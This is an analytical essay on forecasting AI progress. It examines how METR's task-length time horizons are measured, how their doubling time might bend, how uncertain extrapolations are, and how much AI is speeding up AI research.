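Here $L$ is research labour, both human and AI, and $C$ is the computing power used for research. This is growth accounting with fixed shares, so the elasticity of substitution is 1. Suppose AI multiplies $L$ by $K$. Each extra unit of compute then produces $K^{0.55}$ times as much progress as before, and at a constant price it is worth adding compute until $C$ has also grown by a factor of $K$. Progress becomes $K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$ times as fast. In logarithms, labour accounts for 55% of the increase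 and compute for 45%.

Applied to METR's 80%, this split attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, and leaves 20% unexplained. If the pace doubles, AI contributes a factor of about 1.36, compute about 1.28 and the unexplained part about 1.15. To contribute its share, AI would have to make research labour only about 1.7 times as productive, which is close to the 1.6 that *My picture of the present in AI* gave for engineering. Without any extra compute, AI would have to make research labour about 2.7 times as productive.

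The calculation assumes that Anthropic could buy as much compute as it wanted at a constant price. It probably couldn't, since chips are scarce and the company also needs them for training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) gives Tadepalli's answer that AI would deserve 80% of the credit it shares with compute only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold each time Anthropic doubled its research compute. Some staff comments in METR's report also describe compute as a bottleneck. One researcher was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on writing code.

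METR and Tadepalli are partly answering different questions. In Tadepalli's model, Anthropic buys the extra compute because AI has given its researchers more to test. If AI's help vanished, 80% of the acceleration would disappear if Anthropic cut its research compute to match, but only 44% would if it kept the compute. The distinction matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the acceleration counts only if it is plausibly due to AI doing the research and not to more compute or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

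Better data or more reinforcement learning raises the level of AI capability, while AI's help with research raises the rate at which such improvements arrive, which steepens the trend line. But if each further doubling takes more research than the last, as it did for chips, a one-time boost to research speed steepens the line only for a while. Total research effort would then have to keep growing, through better AI, more compute or more people, to hold a doubling time of 3.6 months.

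## Could the straight line come from how task length is measured?

Engineers can count transistors directly, but a time horizon is a statistical estimate on a scale that METR had to build. A badly chosen scale could make uneven progress look like a straight line, or make steady progress look curved.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's expanded set has 228 tasks. Typically, about four software engineers make a timed attempt at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because too few people succeeded or the timings were unusable. Cotra notes that this happens more often with long tasks. METR then fits the logistic curve introduced earlier to each AI's results to find the task length at which the AI succeeds 50% of the time. For example, an AI that succeeds at 80%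 of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks has a time horizon of one hour.

METR uses the AI's release date only to place the finished estimate on the chart, not to calculate it, so the fit can't force the points onto a straight line over time. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, who wrote the most thorough statistical critique of the chart, accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding. Other falling curves fitted to the same results also give exponential growth, so the logistic shape isn't responsible for it.

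Errors in the human times affect the height of the line more than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow by a typical person-to-person difference, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but this would shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

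An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the line. Suppose METR gave its longest tasks to its strongest engineers, who finished them in 16 hours, half the time that the engineers on the one-hour tasks would have needed. Those tasks should then count as 32 hours, so the increase from one hour would be five doublings instead of four, and the true doubling time would be a fifth shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

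### Why steady scores give exponential horizons

METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly in the logarithm of their length, so there are about as many between one and two hours as between one and two minutes. If an AI passes every task shorter than its horizon and fails the rest, each doubling of the horizon adds about the same number of passes. The tasks range from roughly two seconds to 30 hours, which is 15.7 doublings, so each doubling should add about 6.4 percentage points to the score. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, found about 6 points in the actual data. A score that rises by the same number of points every year therefore corresponds to a horizon that grows exponentially.

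The even spacing of METR's task lengths can't create the exponential alone. If METR added a hundred one-minute tasks, every model's total score would change, but its horizon would hardly move, because the horizon is the task length at which success falls to one half, regardless of how many tasks there are at each length. The even spacing explains why the score and the logarithm of the horizon follow the same path, but not why that path is fairly straight.

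Lewis's answer is that human working time explodes as tasks get harder. In psychology, a common model of how long people take over test questions is

$$\ln t = d - a,$$

where $d$ is the difficulty of the question and $a$ is the person's ability. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by the same factor. Now suppose an AI has an even chance on tasks whose difficulty equals its own ability. Its horizon is the time a person needs for those tasks:

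$$h = e^{\,a_{\text{AI}} - a_{\text{human}}}$$

If the AI's ability rises by equal steps, its horizon grows exponentially because of how people slow down on hard problems. The model also implies that a task's length depends on who does it. On tasks taken from maintaining METR's own code, METR's staff were about ten times as fast as the hired engineers, so a task that took the engineers two hours took the staff about 12 minutes. If the staff were ten times as fast on every task, timing only them would have lowered the line tenfold without changing the doubling time.

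Lewis thinks that reading the hours literally leads to absurd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, so a literal reading implies that one version upgrade was a bigger advance than the entire earlier history of AI. I don't find this decisive. Whenever transistor counts more than double, the increase is also larger than all earlier increases combined, and people don't generally consider counting transistors absurd. Lewis's objection applies only if the hours are supposed to measure something like intelligence. They are a reasonable unit for estimating how much paid work an AI could take on.

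### Equal ratios and equal gains

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced it with a flexible curve fitted to the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Their curve predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all 12 measures they tried.

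Because of this flat stretch, equal ratios on METR's scale are not equal gains in ability. Under the flexible curve, an AI should cross the stretch quickly, and the trend line should jump there.

METR's published line has no such jump because METR drew a straight line through the flat stretch and so, in effect, measured each AI's ability and converted it to minutes. The same statistical model also gives each AI an ability score, which is based on its results on every task and can be interpreted without human times. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores to fit METR's scale, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did.

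On an ability scale, the succession account only has to explain equal steps, whereas each generation of chips had to add far more transistors than the last. Reinforcement learning only had to add about as much ability per year as pretraining had. But an ability score of this kind measures the odds of passing METR's tasks, and a different set of tasks could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

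Lewis argues that this has already happened, and that the acceleration of 2024 may be partly an illusion. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single actions, while the longer ones require many actions in a row. Raising the reliability of each action from 95% to 97% adds two percentage points to the success rate on a single-action task, but raises it from 36% to 54% on a task with 20 actions. Steady progress would look slow on the short tasks and faster once models reached the long ones. The benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index changed in a similar way. Many of those introduced from 2024 onwards test multi-step reasoning and separate models more sharply. If so, the two measures share a flaw, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

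The join between the two kinds of task produces an odd result. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the extra passes make the fitted curve steeper and it then crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The timing fits less well. GPT-4, released in 2023, already had a horizon of about four minutes, beyond the single actions that take people seconds. If Lewis is right, the older, slower doubling time is the one that is wrong. Horizons of an hour or more are far above the join, so the join can't explain how fast they have grown since early 2025.

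### Missing skills

These arguments say how ability turns into hours, but not why ability should rise so steadily. One possible mechanism treats a long task as a series of steps, each of which might need something the AI can't do. If a share $q$ of all possible steps is beyond it, its chance of completing a task with $n$ steps, and the number of steps at which that chance is one half, are

$$p = (1-q)^n, \qquad n_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{0.69}{q}.$$

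If the AI can't do 2% of steps, it has an even chance of finishing a 34-step task. At 1%, that length rises to 69 steps. The horizon doubles whenever the share of steps the AI can't do halves, so exponential growth in the horizon means that this share shrinks by a constant percentage each year.

More training data could produce this. Suppose the missing share halves each time developers quadruple the relevant data, and they quadruple it every year. The horizon would then double every year. Like the learning curve for chips, this explanation doesn't show why the input should grow at a constant rate. It also assumes a power law between data and missing skills that hasn't been measured. If the explanation is right, the horizon's growth would slow when the growth in data did.

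The formula implies that the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six, so success falls off more gradually with task length than it would if every step carried the same risk. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ a good deal in how many unfamiliar steps they contain. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the pairings of an AI with a task, the AI either passed every run or failed every run, while METR's model with independent runs predicts about 60%. This suggests that failures come more from lacking a skill than from random slips.

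Some forecasters argue that the trend must get steeper because AI lacks only a finite number of human skills, and few of those can matter for a ten-day task but not for a one-day task. Suppose an AI that can do six-minute tasks needs 40 more skills to do one-hour tasks, another 20 to do ten-hour tasks and another 10 to do 100-hour tasks. If it gained ten skills a year, these tenfold increases would take four years, two years and one year.

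In the range METR has measured, though, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then starts climbing again. If longer tasks required steadily fewer new skills, the rise would keep slowing. Skills needed for longer work may also take longer to learn, because examples are rarer and feedback is slower. The argument about fewer new skills is often combined with another, that an AI able to do anything a person can do must have an infinite horizon, so the line must eventually shoot upwards. That follows only if the horizon is defined by comparison with people. METR averages the times of successful attempts, which are an unrepresentative sample at extreme lengths. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but most mathematicians would have taken longer or never finished.

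### Horizons inside the companies

A scale based on how long tasks take humans can be sound for METR's tasks and still be a poor guide to other work. Nguyen and Fithian cite two earlier studies, one on video understanding and one on a broad range of paid work, in which human completion time predicted AI success poorly.

The strongest challenge comes from data on AI companies' own research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons at 80% success. It gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

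But Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from METR's horizons using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index; METR did not measure it. METR's November result was up to 27 hours at *50%* success. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the equivalent is roughly five to seven hours, which is still 20 to 35 times OpenAI's figure. Naam's comparison using the same models on both sides gives similar ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

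It shrinks again at 50% success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If this and the 12-minute figure describe the same kind of work, the internal 50% horizon is a little over two hours, about 11 times the 80% horizon. METR's ratio between the two horizons is about half that.

Impossible tasks could produce such a gap. Real assignments sometimes depend on a missing file or an idea that doesn't work. If one assignment in eight were impossible for any AI, a success curve like METR's would put the 50% horizon at about 11 times the 80% horizon. If one in five were impossible, the 80% horizon would be zero, however good the AI was. Naam's addendum lists impossible tasks as one of three objections from critics. The others are that the capability index may be the wrong measure and that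 Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam's data can't rule out that last possibility because Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

Whether the gap is growing matters more for the doubling time than how large it is. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This casts more doubt on the slope than the size of the gap does, though four months is a short record and the work was changing. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described researchers giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, the success rate on tasks of a given length will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

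According to the same September post, OpenAI's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. They could still fail more than half of shorter tasks, because success depends so much on the type of work. By Udinmwen's account, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

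METR has found a similar unevenness with tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found models improving on tasks that are hard to score. It is unknown how fast time horizons on these tasks are growing, because measuring a time horizon requires a clear line between success and failure, which much of this work lacks.

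## How far ahead can a constant AI doubling time be trusted?

Anyone who extends the line of AI time horizons assumes that it won't bend before the forecast date. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that it had already bent. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which the horizon grows by fewer hours each year, fell on 6 June 2025. They wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, but they still considered it plausible that such growth would continue.

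### A ceiling of three and a half hours

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025 implies a ceiling of twice that month's value. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's August 2025 figures as 92 minutes for o3, released that April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve must have been at about 1.7 hours in June, which puts its ceiling at about three and a half hours.

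| Model | Time horizon | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.4 |
| Best public models, November 2026 | up to 27 hours | 7.7 |

METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, so a model had passed the forecast's ceiling before the forecast came out. Opus 4.6 followed eleven days after the preprint. Its horizon is very uncertain, but even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

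The curve went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, not in its logarithm. A 10% error for GPT-5, which has a horizon of 137 minutes, then counts as 14 minutes, while a hundredfold error for GPT-2, which has a horizon of two seconds, counts as about three minutes at most. The newest models therefore determine the shape of the curve almost alone. In a rough check, a logistic curve with this ceiling and inflection date that passes through one hour in late February 2025 gives GPT-4 a horizon of about eight seconds instead of four minutes. The curve is wrong there by a factor of almost 30, but the fit counts the error as less than four minutes.

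By this measure, the logistic curve looked far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. If the units are minutes, as the size of the numbers suggests, the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. But a constant doubling time means a straight line on a log plot, where the early models count as much as the late ones.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a model with two drivers:

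$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big[1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the quality of the base model, and $r$ is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning. When both $b$ and $r$ are logistic, the fit puts the inflection point of $b$ in November 2024 and that of $r$ in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens. A horizon of one hour in March 2025 that doubles every seven months reaches about five hours by July 2026. Opus 4.6 already had a horizon more than twice that long in February 2026, so the forecast was too low even before its predicted plateau.

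The logistic version of this model fitted much better than a version with exponential drivers, which had a mean squared error of 2,875. This is weak evidence for S-curves, because the exponential version's poor score can't be due to its shape. With $\gamma_2$ close to zero, it becomes a single exponential like METR's, which had an error of only 340. Ge and colleagues had fitted the two-driver models to results on individual tasks and then scored them on horizons, and they acknowledged that the comparison was unfair.

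Unlike the drivers in Ge and colleagues' theorem, reasoning can steepen the line when it starts, because the bracket in the formula equals 1 until then. Their fitted model flattens because it contains only two drivers. They say that the plateau is built in, and that only people who know the field can judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming. No one could have settled that question from data up to November 2025, or shown from the same data that pretraining, which the model placed past its midpoint, would speed up again at OpenAI in 2026.

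### Looking for a ceiling from below

More careful fitting would not have found the true ceiling, if there is one. Let $E$ be the exponential that an S-curve follows at first. The logistic formula can be rearranged as

$$L = E\left(1 - \frac{L}{K}\right),$$

so the curve falls below its exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has used. At 5% of the ceiling, it is 5% too low. Time horizons are uncertain by far more than that, and a shortfall of 5% or even 20% would disappear in the scatter.

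By the time the horizon falls far below the exponential trend, it is already close to its ceiling. Suppose the horizon follows an S-curve with an early doubling time of 3.6 months, METR measures a new leading model every two months, and each measurement is typically off the curve by a factor of 1.5. When the horizon reaches half its ceiling, its growth rate has halved, so the true doubling time is 7.2 months. A straight line fitted to the last six points would give a doubling time of about five months, with a one-standard-error range of 3.7 to 7.8 months. A forecaster could not confidently rule out that the doubling time was still 3.6 months, even though the horizon could double only once more.

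Going from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it takes 3.2 early doubling times, or a little under a year at 3.6 months each. So even with much better data, the chart would give only months of warning.

A trend can also appear to bend because the test has run out of hard tasks. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Kinniment and colleagues needed harder tasks to measure a horizon of 27 hours. With the old tasks, horizons might have seemed to level off somewhere above 16 hours, however capable the models became.

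### Lasting about as long again

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander listed Ge and colleagues' curve first among examples of forecasters announcing too early that a trend was bending. UN demographers kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters kept expecting solar installations to stop growing. Alexander argued that every exponential has to flatten eventually, but not necessarily when someone analyses it.

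The list is selective. Someone could make a comparable list of forecasts that extended a trend too far, such as the 2009 forecast that hard disks would cost $3 a terabyte. Neither list shows how likely a trend is to bend in a particular year.

For that, Alexander used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Suppose a trend has run for $a$ years, and we have come across it at a random point in its life. The share of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend lasts at least another $s$ years if that share is below $a/(a+s)$, so

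$$P(\text{lasts another } s \text{ years}) = \frac{a}{a+s}.$$

With $s = a$ the chance is one half, so the median remaining life is $a$. The average is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. Alexander dated the AI trend from 2019, which makes $a$ seven years, and gave a 22% chance that it would end within two years, which matches 1 − 7/9. Laplace's rule, applied to seven yearly trials, gives almost the same answer, 20%. Both rules assume that trends differ in durability and that we know nothing about how durable this one is.

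The answer depends heavily on what counts as the trend. AI has improved rapidly since 2019, but the present doubling time is more recent. Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April or October 2024, depending on the measure, which is about two and a half years ago. Alexander's essay supports using the 2024 start, because it counts from the last time the trend changed shape.

| Trend assumed to start | Chance of lasting 1 more year | 2 more years | 5 more years |
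|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 88% | 78% | 58% |
| 2024 | 71% | 56% | 33% |

There is a 22% chance that rapid improvement stops within two years and a 44% chance that the doubling time changes. It could get longer or shorter, and the last change shortened it. The starting date of the current trend is also debatable. Nguyen and Fithian found that AI moves easily through the range from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, and leading models were in the upper part of that range around 2024. If the speed-up came partly from the measurement scale, the older starting date deserves more weight.

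If each doubling uses up some of the available ideas and money, a trend's age may also be better measured in doublings than in calendar years. The horizon has doubled 15.6 times since GPT-2, and two more years at one doubling every 3.6 months would add 6.7 doublings. Measuring age this way raises the estimated chance that the trend ends within two years from 22% to 30%.

Alexander recommends the rule only to people who have no model of what drives the trend. It gives the same chance of a bend to a technology near a known physical limit as to one far from any such limit.

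### How errors grow with distance

Lindy's law gives the chance of a break but not the size of the error. Farmer and Lafond derived the error for their random walk with drift. The forecaster takes the average yearly change over the past $m$ years and extends it from the latest value. If $v$ is the estimated variance of the yearly changes (the square of their standard deviation), the expected squared error in the logarithm after $T$ years is

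$$v\left(T + \frac{T^2}{m}\right)\cdot\frac{m-1}{m-3}.$$

The $T$ in the bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate year by year. The $T^2/m$ comes from error in the estimated slope, because a few years of noisy data give a slightly wrong average and the forecast repeats that error every year. The two terms are equal when $T = m$, so the slope becomes the larger source of error when the forecast covers more years than the data. The last factor accounts for estimating the noise from the same few points.

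Transistor costs fell about 150-fold in a typical decade. A ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 6.4 if it is based on five yearly changes, or 2.7 if it is based on twenty.

This formula assumes one slope that never changes, disturbed by independent shocks that are as likely to speed progress up as to slow it down. Farmer and Lafond knew that several of their technologies had changed slope, but they kept those cases in when they tested their forecasts on past data. They found that the changes were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. That is reassuring for the kinds of technology they studied, mostly chemicals that got cheaper by a few per cent a year. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by an average of 0.84 a year in natural logarithms. The AI time horizon has risen faster, by 1.2 a year on the same scale in METR's original estimate and 2.3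 in its latest one.

Technologies that improved faster also had noisier records. Farmer and Lafond found that the standard deviation of the yearly changes was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement, and they knew of no reason to expect this in advance. If the same relation holds for AI, which is outside the range of their data, then METR's first forecast, based on six years of data and a doubling time of seven months, would have a typical error of a factor of between five and six after 20 months. The forecast actually missed by a factor of about four between March 2025 and November 2026, which is within the typical error.

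A longer record reduces the error only if the slope has stayed the same. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 131 days for models since 2023. Over one year, the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by 3.6 and the faster one by 6.9. The recent estimate is also less stable. When METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the whole-period figure changed by less than a day, but the figure since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, near the bottom of its earlier confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. Forecasters who use the recent estimate because the steadier one may be out of date are therefore relying on a figure that depends on METR's choice of tasks.

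### From 27 hours to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month within five years. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. From 27 hours, the number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2 \frac{167}{27} \approx 2.6.$$

The table counts from November 2026, when METR published the 27-hour figure.

| Assumption | Months needed | Date reached |
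|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 9.5 | September 2027 |
| Every 3.6 months for half a year, then every 7 | 12.7 | December 2027 |
| Every 7 months | 18.4 | June 2028 |
| Every 3.6 months, next driver a year late | 21.5 | September 2028 |
| Every 7 months, next driver a year late | 30.4 | June 2029 |

If a driver arrives a year late, everything after it moves back 12 months at either the fast or the slow doubling time, which is more than the nine months between the two. EUV lithography and heat-assisted disks each arrived about fifteen years after their first target dates, so assuming a one-year delay is not pessimistic.

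In March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, a seven-month doubling time put the same milestone in the middle of 2029. The same doubling time now gives June 2028, because the horizon grew faster than the seven-month trend for 20 months and the forecast now starts from a higher point. A forecaster who updates the starting point regularly can therefore get useful dates even from a doubling time that is somewhat wrong.

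Errors in the doubling time matter more for distant targets because they add up with every doubling. A year of work, about 2,000 hours, is 6.2 doublings away. Reaching it would take 22 months at the fast rate and 43 at the slow one, a gap of 21 months, compared with nine for a month of work. If the doubling time started at 3.6 months and each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach a month of work less than a month earlier than at a constant rate, but a year of work about five months earlier.

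The starting point is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, which brings the date forward by one or two months at the fast rate.

The forecaster's definition of "able to do" a task has a larger effect. All the dates above are for 50% success. If horizons at 80% success are still four to six times shorter, AI would reach month-long tasks at that level seven to nine months later at the fast rate. Naam's figure for the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks was about 12 minutes. Even if that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would need almost three years to reach 167 hours, and Naam's data suggest slower growth. The dates in the table apply to self-contained tasks with checkable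 answers, mostly in software. AI could do month-long tasks of this kind long before it could take over a month of an employee's ordinary work.

Farmer and Lafond's formula, which uses only the first and last points of the record, gives a rough idea of the total uncertainty. The horizon grew from GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 to 27 hours in November 2026, an average doubling time of six months. At that rate it would reach 167 hours in about 16 more months. If AI progress is as noisy as the fast-moving technologies they studied, the typical error at that date is a factor of about five. The horizon in early 2028 could easily be from 32 hours, barely above today's, to about 870, or five months of work. Those technologies improved much more slowly than AI, and the noise estimate may be too high. But a range of only a few months around September 2027 would require a much steadier slope than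 the record has shown so far.

Lindy's law gives the fast forecast better odds. Counting from 2024, the present trend has a 76% chance of lasting the nine and a half months that forecast requires, and a 57% chance of lasting the 22 months needed to reach tasks that take a year of work.

### Forecasting each driver separately

Someone who understands what drives a trend should be able to predict it better than either rule does. In the airspeed example, an engineer could have estimated how fast the last type of engine would go, and an economist could have seen that nobody would pay for the next one. AI forecasters know a good deal about the supply of chips and the money available to buy them. They also know that spending on reinforcement learning can't grow faster than training budgets for long.

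The drivers' growth rates add on a log plot, so a forecaster can calculate the new doubling time after one driver ends. Doubling every 3.6 months is 3.3 doublings a year, and doubling every seven months is 1.7. If the drivers that arrived in 2024 supply the difference of 1.6 doublings a year, the doubling time returns to seven months when they run out, as in the second row of the table. A forecaster can then look for evidence of when those drivers will run out instead of waiting for a bend in the chart. This method is limited because nobody has measured how much each driver adds to the time horizon.

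The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built one of the most detailed models of this kind. The model simulates how AI speeds up AI research, which in turn improves AI. Its main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company forced to choose would keep its AI researchers over the best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain how a single new observation disrupted the model's forecasts.

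The observation was METR's assessment of Anthropic. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a log scale, AI alone makes progress $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model.

Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated runs that matched the new figure. In those runs, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later, because the remaining runs had been growing more slowly. They compared this with several simpler methods:

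| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, runs matching a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Recent trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported gains in productivity | mid-2028 |

Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model, but it works best when results like the observed one were already likely under the model. Here it discards more than 96% of the runs. The remaining runs may have reached 1.7 through unusual combinations of assumptions, which also determine how those runs continue.

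The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and applying the same 80% puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. According to METR, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were unsure about it too. If Tadepalli is right that extra computing power accounts for much of the speed-up, AI's direct contribution is nearer 1.4. The update would be much smaller at the low end of these ranges.

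The group's earlier forecasts erred in both directions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, included a time-horizon curve that steepens continuously. In August 2025, when GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. That would have taken more than three doublings in under five months. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a 4.9-hour horizon, but only at 50% success. Yet Lifland and colleagues read METR's assessment as putting AI's effect on research in November 2026 five months ahead of the same scenario. A model can overestimate the speed of one driver and underestimate that of another, and its forecast of the final date may not reveal either error.

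The driver-based approach makes it easier to see which news matters. An extra data point can shift the slope of a trend line only a little, whereas a model of AI research has to change if AI contributes more to that research than expected. Such a model can also include decisions that a trend line leaves out. For example, Lifland and colleagues argue that companies and governments should deliberately slow development, but their dates assume that this does not happen.

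So far, though, the extra detail has not produced narrower forecasts. The dates in Lifland and colleagues' comparison span about 16 months, while changing the doubling time from 3.6 to seven months moves the projected date for AI doing a month of work by nine months. The two ranges are only loosely comparable because they concern different milestones. Lifland and colleagues also checked their model's parameters and structure for the reason it had missed the speed-up, but could not reach a firm conclusion.
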